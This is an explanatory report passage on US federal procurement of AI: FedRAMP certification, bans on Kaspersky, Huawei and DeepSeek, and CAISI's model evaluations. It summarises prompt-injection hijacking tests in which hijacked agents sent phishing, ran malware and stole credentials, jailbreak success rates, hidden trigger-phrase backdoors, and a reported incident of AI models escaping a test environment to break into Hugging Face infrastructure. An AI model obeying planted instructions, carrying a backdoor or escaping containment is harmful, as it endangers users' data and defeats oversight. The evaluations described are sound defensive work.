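Even if a developer accepts every term of GSA's clause, each agency must also approve the security of the cloud service that runs the model before using it. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which GSA operates, reviews cloud services centrally so that each agency does not have to do a full review itself. Suppliers are excluded if they have not produced the required security evidence, and FedRAMP does not keep a list of banned companies. A supplier may lack that evidence because its security is weak, or only because the process would cost more than the sales would bring in.

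Congress wrote the program into law at the end of 2022 with the FedRAMP Authorization Act, which also amended FISMA. The act gives FedRAMP assessments a "presumption of adequacy", so an agency may treat an assessment as good enough and reuse it. In July 2024 OMB replaced the program's guidance with memorandum M-24-15. According to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*, OMB wanted many more approved services, automated reviews and an end to separate government versions of commercial products.

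Even with the presumption, an agency must grant its own authorization to operate before it can use the service. FedRAMP also called its own approval an "authorization" until 2026, when it changed the term to "certification" to avoid confusion, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains.

An agency can therefore buy a service that FedRAMP has not certified. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification* (2026), a July 28 memo, forbids the department's buyers to state or imply that a bidder needs an existing certification to compete or win. The service must still pass the department's own security review before it goes into operation. After the award, the vendor must supply at least a security assessment report, data-flow diagrams, an inventory and vulnerability scans. This helps newcomers, who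 no longer have to pay for certification before they have a customer. But a company could now win the contract and then fail the review, after the department has turned the other bidders away.

### Impact levels and certification classes

Before choosing a cloud service, an agency rates its own system by how much harm would result if data were leaked or altered, or if the system went down. The harm is limited at the Low level, serious at Moderate, and severe or catastrophic at High. *Navigating FedRAMP's Move to Certification Classes*, by the compliance consultancy Continuum GRC, lists law enforcement data and healthcare records as examples of High-level data.

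FedRAMP used to sort cloud services by the same three levels. Since 2026 it has used four classes, and it warns agencies not to equate them with the old levels. According to FedRAMP, a class shows how much evidence the provider has agreed to supply, "not the level of security or protection provided". A Class B company may have better defenses than a Class C company but be unwilling to report on them as often.

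| Class | Nearest old level | Presumed adequate for | Outside assessment | Automated checks per security indicator (20x route) | History of results (20x route) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Pilots, testing and very low-risk uses | Optional, but a recent commercial audit or similar is mandatory | Optional | Optional |
| B | Low | Most Low systems | Mandatory | One, recommended | Recommended |
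| C | Moderate | Most Low and Moderate systems | Mandatory | At least two | 6 months |
| D | High | Most systems at any level | Mandatory | At least four | 18 months |

Providers can currently prove their security in two ways. On the older route, Rev5, they document how they meet a long list of controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These controls include managing accounts, limiting failed logins and training staff to recognize insider threats. On the newer route, FedRAMP 20x, providers report on Key Security Indicators, which are outcomes such as restricting network traffic or logging changes, and use automated checks to verify many of them continuously.

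The certification rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in June require an outside assessor to have examined a Class B, C or D service within the three months before the application. If the assessment is between three and nine months old, the assessor need only review what has changed. The provider hires the assessor, which gives the assessor some reason to be lenient. FedRAMP counters this mainly by controlling who may do the assessments. FedRAMP (2026) accepts reports only from assessors it recognizes, and an assessor that has lost its recognition twice cannot get it back.

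### How a service loses its certification

A certified provider must undergo an independent assessment every year, publish regular reports for its agency customers, and tell them about serious vulnerabilities and significant changes. It does not normally need FedRAMP's permission to make those changes. If a developer replaces the model behind a chatbot and the replacement counts as a significant change, each agency must decide for itself whether its authorization still holds.

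FedRAMP's clearest recent threat to revoke certification followed an email test. In 2025, many of its messages warning providers about an emergency directive went to neglected inboxes, so it made a working security inbox a condition of certification. When it tested the inboxes in July 2026, the providers of 652 services replied, but the providers of ten did not, even after repeated follow-ups and appeals through their agency customers. FedRAMP (2026) named all ten services, including some from Accenture and CGI, and gave the providers until August 4 to submit a corrective action plan or lose certification the next day.

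FedRAMP treats other failures similarly. A provider without proper incident reporting has three months to set it up, after which FedRAMP may revoke its certification. New rules on evaluating and reporting vulnerabilities become mandatory on December 7, 2026, and FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that does not follow them after March 7, 2027. Between those dates, a provider that does not yet comply can keep its certification under a corrective action plan, but every agency will be told of it.

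Revocation is much narrower than debarment because it applies to one service and leaves the company free to bid for other work. An agency that already uses the service would have to decide whether its own authorization is still justified without the FedRAMP assessment it relied on.

Established suppliers could also lose their approval if they don't move to the new system. FedRAMP will take no new Rev5 applications after June 11, 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026), and Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* predicts that existing Rev5 approvals will end by the end of 2028.

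### Priority for AI services

FedRAMP announced 20x in March 2025 and within five months had opened a priority lane for AI. GSA (2025) said this followed a recommendation from the FedRAMP Board and the Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council, which brings together agencies' technology heads. The lane was for chatbots that federal workers would use routinely. To enter it, a service had to meet five criteria set out by FedRAMP (2025):

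- business features such as single sign-on and access by role
- a guarantee that customers' data stays separate, and that nothing a model learns from a customer's data leaves that customer's environment without permission
- demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the CIO Council
- availability through the Multiple Award Schedule
- the ability to meet the 20x requirements within two months

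The demand criterion favored companies that agencies already knew. In Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025), Federal CIO Greg Barbaccia was open about this, saying that a product "in high demand" that met the criteria would get "the attention it deserves". None of the criteria covered how the developer protected its model weights.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list, which it joined on September 2, 2025. OpenAI planned to have a Low approval by early November, but the government was shut down from October 1 to November 12. FedRAMP's public catalogue, the marketplace, dates the service's certified status to January 9, 2026, four months after it joined the list. That date may refer to the Low approval. OpenAI (2026) announced approval at the Moderate level on April 27, almost eight months after the service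 joined the list.

OMB had hoped to eliminate separate government products, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes a separate version that initially lacks some commercial features.

All the early 20x approvals were pilots. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, received the first full Class C certification under the permanent rules in the fall of 2026 (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). At that point, no company had a full 20x certification in Class B or D. ChatGPT held a pilot certification in Class C, and Google's Gemini for Government held one in Class B. Nearly 100 products had begun the process, including one from Anthropic, whose Claude models had received a High authorization in June 2025.

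### Selling a chatbot directly or through a cloud company

Suppose Northfield, the invented developer from the earlier example, wants to sell the benefits agency a chatbot that runs on Northfield's servers. It first lists the product in the FedRAMP marketplace, then decides which of its systems belong to the service and documents how data moves between them. It sets up the automated checks and hires a recognized assessor. Northfield must have verified the application's description of the service within the previous seven days. After certification, the agency reviews the evidence, adds any safeguards its own use requires and decides whether to authorize the service.

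FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* advises most new sellers to start with Class A. This class is for commercial products that have already passed a SOC 2 Type II audit, a common private-sector check of how well security controls work over several months. FedRAMP (2026) explains that the classes are meant to be progressive, so a provider can invest more and offer more assurance as agencies' interest grows.

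Class A would do little to help Northfield win this customer, because the disability claims contain medical records. If the agency rates its system High, Class D would be the appropriate class, but in October 2026 FedRAMP was still consulting on the requirements for a Class D pilot. Northfield could instead apply for Class C and hope that the agency accepts extra safeguards to cover the difference.

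Licensing the model to an authorized cloud company, as Northfield did before, would often be easier. The cloud company would deal with FedRAMP, and Northfield would not need its own certification. Alternatively, Northfield could keep control of the product and run it in a rented, approved environment. Knox Systems (2026), a hosting company, announced in August that Fieldguide, which makes AI tools for auditors, had reached the Moderate level through a partnership between the two companies. Older FedRAMP guidance lets a provider count an approved host's controls toward its own requirements.

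FedRAMP does not cover software that an agency installs and runs entirely on its own systems, though the agency must still authorize those systems.

These alternatives make FedRAMP a weak way to exclude a particular developer. Northfield might fail the assessment of its own servers and still supply its model to the same agency through a cloud company. That outcome is sensible if the agency is worried about its data, because the data never goes to Northfield's servers. But changing the host does little to prevent someone inside Northfield from tampering with the model.

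### What the assessors examine

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include within its assessment boundary everything "likely to handle federal customer data" or likely to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The provider draws and documents the boundary itself. The rule does not mention training environments, model weights or corporate networks, so the provider has to apply the test to each.

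Most of a provider's corporate network is outside the area that FedRAMP assesses. The older boundary guidance excluded the services a company uses for daily business, provided they held nothing that could affect the security of the government service. Mondaq's *FedRAMP Releases New Draft Authorization Boundary Guidance* describes a 2025 draft that also let providers leave out corporate email. The same draft included authentication systems, encryption keys and privileged security tools, so the accounts that engineers use to administer the government service would be assessed.

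The *training environment* is probably outside the boundary too, unless the developer trains on federal data. The 2025 draft gave development environments as another example of what a provider might exclude. For AI, there is a reasonable argument for including them, because someone who tampers with training can change how the model handles an agency's documents months later. The words "likely to impact" could be read to cover that risk. But a developer that draws its own boundary has little reason to read them that way, and FedRAMP has not told developers to.

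*Model weights* can be inside or outside the boundary, depending on the copy. The copy on the servers that answer an agency's prompts is inside, because anyone who altered it could alter the answers, but the original on a research cluster appears to be outside. Even for the copy on the servers, the rule protects federal data, and a thief could take the weights without seeing any of that data. A certification is therefore poor evidence that a developer can prevent theft of its models, a problem that Congress took up separately in the 2026 defense act.

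An incident in the summer of 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, illustrates the gap. SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) reports that AI models escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI's government service already had its Moderate approval. The assessment probably would not have covered a test environment that held no federal data and had no connection to that service.

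FedRAMP deliberately kept the scope narrow. Its *Minimum Assessment Standard* argues that broad boundaries complicate an assessment by including components that are unlikely to affect the service. That is reasonable for a program meant to protect government data. A developer may add material about its other systems in a clearly marked supplement, but FedRAMP does not certify what the supplement describes. An agency that cares about the security of model weights could ask for such a supplement and have its own experts review it.

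The certification also does not show whether the model is reliable. The indicators cover areas such as accounts, networks and logs, so a chatbot could meet all of them and still make up facts in a disability claim.

### Too slow, or too easy?

FedRAMP has accepted most of the criticism that it is slow. FedRAMP (2025) reported that, as of July 2024, it had authorized fewer than 350 services in ten years, and more than 75 services that agencies had already authorized were waiting for its review. Over the previous five years, it had averaged fewer than 50 authorizations a year. In September 2025, FedRAMP (2025) predicted that 20x would solve most of the older route's problems at the Low and Moderate levels.

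Before the review began, a company needed an agency to sponsor it, and the sponsor had to complete its own authorization of the service. Schellman, an assessment firm, describes this requirement as historically one of the biggest barriers to the federal market. FedRAMP now says agencies should not have to invest "considerable resources up front" in a service they have not yet used, and companies on the 20x route do not need a sponsor.

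The cost is harder to judge. FedRAMP calls certification "a heavy investment" and offers the lower certification classes as a cheaper way to start. In January 2026 it proposed collecting figures on assessment costs, but it dropped the plan the following month.

Small companies may also struggle with the new rules on vulnerabilities, and some have objected that they lack the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, answered that companies that cannot fix dangerous flaws quickly should not be allowed to sell to agencies. He has a point, since attackers with AI tools can exploit a flaw very quickly, but large companies will find the standard easier to meet.

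The older process was slow but not necessarily thorough. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, found that federal reviewers in 2024 had complained of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" for one of Microsoft's biggest cloud products. The reviewers could not vouch for the product's security, but FedRAMP approved it. Tony Sager, who spent more than three decades at the National Security Agency, called the result "security theater".

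The worry about 20x is that companies have too much control over their own assessment. Crowell & Moring notes that providers are largely expected to define and justify their own security methods. Providers also set the assessment boundary, so a company could pass every automated check while leaving something important outside it. Waterman and his chief of staff reply, in Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP 20x Is Recasting Compliance as Continuous Trust*, that 20x replaces point-in-time assessment with persistent assurance.

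This answers one part of the criticism well, because a daily check should catch an open firewall that a yearly audit can miss. But checking more often does not help if the provider chose the wrong thing to check, so much still depends on the assessor and on the agency official who reads the file. Experience is also limited so far. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot services widely, but admits that it "lacks the necessary data" to demonstrate even that.

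## Bans on named foreign suppliers: Kaspersky, Huawei and DeepSeek

Congress has passed bans specifically against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus maker, against Huawei and four other Chinese equipment makers, and against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. A company banned by name usually has nothing to fix, because Congress objects mainly to the country it comes from, whereas a company that fails a FedRAMP review can fix its service and apply again. Kaspersky and Huawei both sued and lost. In those cases, the courts explained why Congress can exclude a supplier on far less proof than a debarring official would need.

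### Kaspersky

Antivirus software needs access to nearly everything on a computer to find malicious code, so anyone who controls the software can read or damage the files it protects. Kaspersky Lab has its headquarters in Moscow. In the spring of 2017, members of Congress began publicly asking whether federal agencies should be running its products. Senator Marco Rubio asked six heads of intelligence agencies whether they would install Kaspersky software on their own computers, and all six said no.

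The General Services Administration took Kaspersky off its list of approved vendors on July 11, 2017, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* (2017). On September 13, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01, which gave most federal agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems, 60 days to plan the removal and 90 days to start carrying it out. In its public notice, DHS (2017) relied on a law that lets it act against a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, so it did not have to show that anyone had misused the software. Kaspersky had about two months to respond before DHS made its decision final in December.

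Jeanette Manfra, a DHS official, gave a House subcommittee three reasons for the directive. She said that some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, that Russian law let the intelligence agencies compel the company's help and intercept its traffic, and that antivirus software has unusually broad access to the machines it runs on. The second reason applies even if Kaspersky is honest. Another witness told the subcommittee that Russia could use the company's position without its willing cooperation.

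None of these reasons was a defect in the software. Kaspersky Lab (2017) denied having "inappropriate ties with any government", and in its later lawsuit Kaspersky Lab (2018) pointed out that DHS officials had told Congress they had no conclusive evidence that the company had ever helped anyone breach a government system. The closest thing to such evidence was an October 2017 report in The Wall Street Journal that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky software to locate secret files on the home computer of a National Security Agency contractor. Kaspersky denied helping them.

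Congress then replaced the directive with a wider ban. The president signed the defense authorization act for 2018 in December 2017. Starting on October 1, 2018, Section 1634 of the act barred every part of the federal government from using any hardware, software or services that Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part". The directive had covered only "Kaspersky-branded" products and had exempted national security systems. Under the statute, agencies also had to look for Kaspersky code inside other companies' products.

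### Why the ban was not a punishment

Kaspersky sued over both the directive and the statute. It argued that the statute was a bill of attainder, which the Constitution forbids. In England, a bill of attainder was an act of Parliament that sentenced a named person to death without a trial. American courts also apply the prohibition to lesser punishments, because otherwise Congress could convict people by passing laws. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2018) dismissed both suits in May, writing that the security of government networks depends on the ability to act "swiftly against perceived threats".

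On appeal, the D.C. Circuit explained in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (Judge Tatel, 2018) that a law is a bill of attainder if it singles someone out and punishes them. The court assumed, without deciding, that the protection against such laws extends to companies. The government admitted that Section 1634 singled Kaspersky out, so the court had to decide whether the ban was a punishment.

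To decide that, courts ask whether the law, given how heavy a burden it imposes, reasonably serves some purpose other than punishment, whether it resembles punishments that legislatures imposed in the past, and whether the record shows that Congress meant to punish. The first question, called the functional test, matters most.

The functional test compares the law's burden with its stated purpose, and a serious mismatch suggests that the purpose is a pretext. A court becomes suspicious if the law is much harsher than necessary, for instance because it never expires, gives the target no procedural protection or leaves it no way to escape the burden by changing its conduct. It also becomes suspicious if the law applies to one company and leaves out others that are equally dangerous. Congress does not have to choose the mildest measure that would work, but it must have had a legitimate purpose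 when it passed the law, rather than one its lawyers thought of afterwards.

Section 1634 easily passed the test. Kaspersky accepted that protecting federal computers is a legitimate purpose. The court found that the chance of Kaspersky products compromising federal systems was "not insignificant" and that the damage could have been very large. Removing the products was therefore a reasonable response, even though Congress could not know whether anything would have happened. "Congress can do more than identify threats approaching at a distance," Tatel wrote, and it need not wait until they cause provable harm.

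The government therefore did not need to prove wrongdoing, as a punishment would require. A precaution depends only on what might happen, and the court accepted as evidence of that risk expert warnings about Russian law, Russian conduct and the access that antivirus software has.

Kaspersky suggested that Congress could have taken milder measures, such as setting an end date for the ban, letting agencies keep the products if the company left Russia, banning the products but not the services, or leaving the matter to the executive branch's debarment procedure. The court found that each alternative either protected the government less or was hardly easier on Kaspersky. Debarment would have blocked new contracts but left the installed software running, and Kaspersky would have lost its federal sales anyway.

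The company also complained that many other cybersecurity firms do business in Russia. But the experts had warned Congress about Kaspersky in particular, and the court held that a legislature may deal with the most urgent threat first. Another part of Section 1634 helped the government's case by ordering a wider review of how agencies remove suspect products.

Kaspersky's case was weak on the other two questions. In the historical cases, legislatures had barred people such as former Confederate sympathizers and communists from their professions for disloyalty. Kaspersky argued that the law branded it as disloyal too. The court answered that a company's reputation is a commercial asset and that Kaspersky could still sell to everyone else. It described the ban as "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere". Kaspersky's only evidence on motive was a few public statements by Senator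 Jeanne Shaheen, who sponsored the ban, and those were about protecting federal systems.

The ruling does not establish that the warnings were true, because the court consulted the hearing records only to see what Congress had been told. The court also did not review the directive. It dismissed the suit against the directive for lack of standing, because the statute already prohibited everything the directive did and striking it down would not have helped Kaspersky. This is a weakness in suppliers' protection, since an agency can exclude a company on thin evidence and never have to defend its decision if Congress soon enacts a broader ban.

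The court had stressed that Kaspersky could still sell to private customers, but that ended in 2024. *BOD 17-01*, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's official page for the directive, notes that the Commerce Department has barred the company from selling any antivirus or cybersecurity products in the United States.

### Huawei and the companies that use its equipment

Section 889 of the defense act for 2019 is much harder to describe as a customer taking its business elsewhere. It covers telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. It also covers video surveillance and telecommunications equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua when it is used for public safety or national security. The Pentagon can add other companies if it reasonably believes that the Chinese government owns, controls or is otherwise connected to them.

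Part A, which took effect in August 2019, is similar to the Kaspersky ban. It bars agencies from acquiring any equipment, system or service that uses the covered equipment as a "substantial or essential component".

Part B, which took effect a year later, bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses covered equipment as a substantial or essential component of any system, even one unrelated to government work. Suppose a furniture maker sells desks to the Army and has a Huawei router in an office that serves only private customers. Part A allows the Army to buy the desks, since they contain no covered equipment, but Part B prohibits the purchase unless an exception or a waiver applies. The law exempts equipment that can neither route user data nor make it visible, and services that connect to someone else's network, such as phone roaming.

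Huawei sued in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, where its American subsidiary had its headquarters. In February 2020 Judge Amos Mazzant ruled against it, largely following the reasoning in the Kaspersky case. He held that Congress was protecting the networks of the government and its contractors and deciding how to spend federal money. Huawei could still sell to any customer that did not want federal contracts. He also rejected Huawei's claims that the law denied it due process and that Congress had usurped the role of the courts and the executive.

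The argument that customers remain free to choose is weaker here than it was for Kaspersky. A large company with federal business will almost always give up Huawei routers to keep its contracts, so Part B effectively removes Huawei from much of the private market. The security argument is also stronger for a defense contractor, whose office network may give an intruder a way to military data, than for the furniture maker, where an intruder would find little.

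Congress had years of warnings to draw on. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that Huawei and ZTE equipment posed a direct threat to American networks, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recalls in a joint report on Chinese AI. The public part of the 2012 report relied mostly on China's influence over the companies and on their evasive answers, and it did not document a deliberate backdoor. British government experts who examined Huawei's code reported serious engineering defects in 2019, but they did not think the Chinese state had caused them. Section 889 therefore rested on foreign jurisdiction, though there was also some evidence of poor security, and it has no provision for readmitting Huawei if the company repairs its code.

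Contractors found Part B hard to comply with, partly because the government published the implementing rule only a month before it took effect. A bidder must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it uses covered equipment, which means checking the information it already has but does not require an audit. But Hikvision and Dahua cameras were often sold under other brand names, and a company with thousands of leased offices may not know who made the cameras in them. A contractor that discovers covered equipment during a contract must report it within one business day. The government estimated that compliance would cost industry billions of dollars in the first year.

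Part A's restrictions extend to subcontractors, but Part B applies only to the company that holds the federal contract, which therefore does not have to check every supplier's offices for banned equipment.

Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from the phone network was a separate problem. Small rural carriers had kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a replacement program of about $5 billion. The House Homeland Security Committee uses this history to argue for acting earlier on Chinese AI models, which attract customers for the same reasons.

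### How the DeepSeek bans grew

DeepSeek, which belongs to the Chinese hedge fund High Flyer, released its R1 model in January 2025. Within days, the US Navy and NASA told their staff not to use DeepSeek. Texas banned it from state government devices on January 31, and New York and Virginia followed in February. These early bans were mainly about the app, which sends whatever a user types to servers in China. Officials could also cite a concrete security failure, because in late January researchers at the security company Wiz had found a DeepSeek database containing users' chat histories open to the internet.

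The US defense act for 2026 became law in December 2025. Section 1532 gave the Pentagon 30 days to exclude DeepSeek's and High Flyer's AI and remove it from its systems, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group that tracks AI laws. The ban also covers AI from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, says the ban also includes companies that appear on certain government lists or are subject to foreign influence.

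Contractors may not use the banned AI in their work for the Pentagon. This restriction is narrower than Part B of the Huawei law, since a contractor's purely private use seems to fall outside the ban. But it can be difficult to tell whether a product is covered. The law firm Freshfields says contractors must look into the origins and ownership of the AI they use. For example, a coding assistant from a California start-up may run on a modified Chinese model, and the start-up may not advertise this.

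Section 1532 is also more flexible than the Kaspersky statute. The Secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, training, evaluation, or activities such as counterterrorism and counterintelligence, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Another provision, Section 6604, bans DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems and gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write the first standards for the ban, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*.

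Until October 2026, civilian agencies had no equivalent ban apart from their own internal rules. DHS then ordered DeepSeek's technology removed from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would replace this patchwork with a general rule. A federal council would keep a public list of AI from companies in the same four countries, and agencies could not buy or use anything on it without an exception, such as for research or testing. A company could get off the list by showing that an adversary did not control it. Neither Kaspersky nor Huawei had that option, though a company based in Beijing would have little chance of showing this.

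Congress was also still working on the 2027 defense act in mid-October 2026. The House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the drafts have provisions on AI procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities.

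### The app and the downloaded model

"DeepSeek" can mean a service in China or model weights stored on an agency's own computer. The developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model without further dealings with the company. Eric Hartford distinguishes three cases in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He builds open models and strongly opposes the American campaign against Chinese ones, but his distinction is sound regardless of one's view of the campaign.

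| How an agency runs the model | Who receives the prompts | Can DeepSeek change the model later? | Do weaknesses from training remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app or programming interface | DeepSeek, in China | Yes, at any time | Yes, unless the service filters them |
| Downloaded weights, hosted by an American cloud company | The cloud company | No | Yes, unless the host adds protection |
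| Downloaded weights on the agency's own servers | Nobody outside the agency | No | Yes, unless the agency adds protection |

The case against DeepSeek's app is much like the case against Kaspersky. DeepSeek holds the data, and Chinese law can compel the company to hand it over. Hartford agrees that this is a real problem, but invites readers to run the downloaded model locally, watch their network traffic and see that it sends nothing.

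That test is persuasive for a chatbot that only answers questions, but it is much less useful for an agent that can open files, send email and run programs. The danger is hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, warns that a hijacked agent may send out the user's sensitive data or download and run malicious code. This risk is the same whether the weights are hosted in Virginia or Beijing, because the agent has access to the agency's network and the attacker can be anyone.

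### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published the main technical evidence on September 30, 2025, eight months after the first bans. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself rather than using the company's service. The results therefore apply to downloaded models, which makes them more useful for procurement than another warning about the app.

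In the hijacking tests, the models worked as agents in a simulated environment while attackers tried to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow the attackers' instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials.

Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which the user tries to get the model to ignore its restrictions. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Jailbreaking matters less to a government buyer than hijacking, because the attacker is the model's own user, but it would matter a good deal for a public chatbot on an agency's website.

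CAISI also measured censorship and propaganda. On a set of politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers that matched Chinese Communist Party narratives, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). This is a reliability problem, since an analyst who asks about Taiwan may get a slanted answer even if the agency's data is safe.

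Hartford calls the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". The evaluation did have a political context, since President Trump's AI plan had called for CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Hartford's more specific objections deserve separate answers.

CAISI found no backdoor, spyware or data theft in the weights, so anyone who cites its evaluation as proof of Chinese spying is misusing it. But CAISI also reported that the models were easy to attack, which is a security weakness even if, as Hartford believes, it comes only from cheap safety training.

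Another objection is that CAISI left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama, and so blamed DeepSeek for a weakness that open models share. This is partly wrong, since CAISI's comparison included gpt-oss, which is an open-weight model. The objection still has some merit for hijacking, where the headline figure compares DeepSeek with American "frontier" models. That figure, 12, is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how often the attacks succeeded against DeepSeek or the American models, which a buyer would want to know.

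Tom's Hardware also pointed out that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's newer V3.2, and MeriTalk (2025) noted that the American models tested did not include xAI's Grok, which had produced misinformation and hateful language.

Hartford also objects to private benchmarks because outsiders cannot reproduce the results, but developers can train on public tests, deliberately or not. CAISI (2026) later found that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report. On CAISI's broader suite, which included non-public tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Private tests are worth having, and CAISI could answer much of the criticism by letting an outside laboratory check them.

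### Later models changed the picture

CAISI's newer evaluations give less support to the idea that Chinese models are uniformly insecure, and they make it harder to dismiss CAISI as a propaganda office. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. In spring 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks. The 2026 evaluation covered capability and cost but not security.

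CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) included security tests. Z.ai is a Beijing company, and GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on it, delivered through emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones.

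GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also let users develop exploits, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). These findings matter for public safety, but they are a poor reason to exclude a model from government use, because criminals can download the weights whether or not an agency buys the model, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

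Censorship depended heavily on the language of the prompt. When CAISI tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. An agency that tested only in English could miss most of the problem, which would most affect people who work on China and ask questions in Chinese.

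### A flaw, or a country?

The DeepSeek bans rest more on the supplier's Chinese ties than on technical evidence, though both played a part. The early bans responded to Chinese jurisdiction over the app's data, and the exposed database supported the case for them. They predated CAISI's evaluation, so they cannot have relied on it. Section 1532 came after the evaluation, and the evidence of hijacking surely helped its supporters, but the law restricts AI according to who made it and where. The Pentagon cannot use GLM-5.2 without a waiver because Z.ai is Chinese, even though the model withstood every public hijacking attack. An American model would remain eligible under this law even if all of those attacks succeeded against it.

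The best defense of a rule based on origin is that testing can miss things. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that Chinese models may behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". For example, a model could have hidden behavior that only a secret trigger phrase sets off. An American developer could plant such behavior too, but a Chinese model is more worrying because, as with Kaspersky, a hostile government could order the company to do so.

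The comparison with Kaspersky is weaker for downloaded weights. Antivirus software receives constant updates from its maker, so Russia could have turned it against the government at any time. A downloaded model does not change unless the agency replaces it. China would have had to arrange any sabotage before release, in a file that the rest of the world could also study. The risk is lower, but nobody can measure it reliably, and it arises again with each new version.

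An intermediate rule would ban the hosted service everywhere, keep Chinese model weights out of agents and sensitive systems, and let agencies run them offline for low-risk work such as translating public documents. Section 1532 allows something like this only through individual waivers. DeepSeek would probably lose if it argued in court that Congress should have written the milder rule, since the D.C. Circuit left that choice to Congress when Kaspersky made a similar argument.

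## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the ruling against it in California

Kaspersky and Huawei lost in court largely because Congress had excluded them. In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded an American company, Anthropic, by designating it under Section 3252, which lets the Secretary of War act without Congress only if certain conditions are met. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Secretary Pete Hegseth had not met those conditions and that the government had punished the company for its speech. As of September, no other American company had received this designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case entry, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

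### A dispute over two restrictions

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. That July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and in August GSA arranged to offer Claude to all three branches of government.

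Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for the public. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both prohibitions were in force when the Pentagon gave the company its Top Secret facility clearance and when GSA and the Pentagon authorized Claude through FedRAMP.

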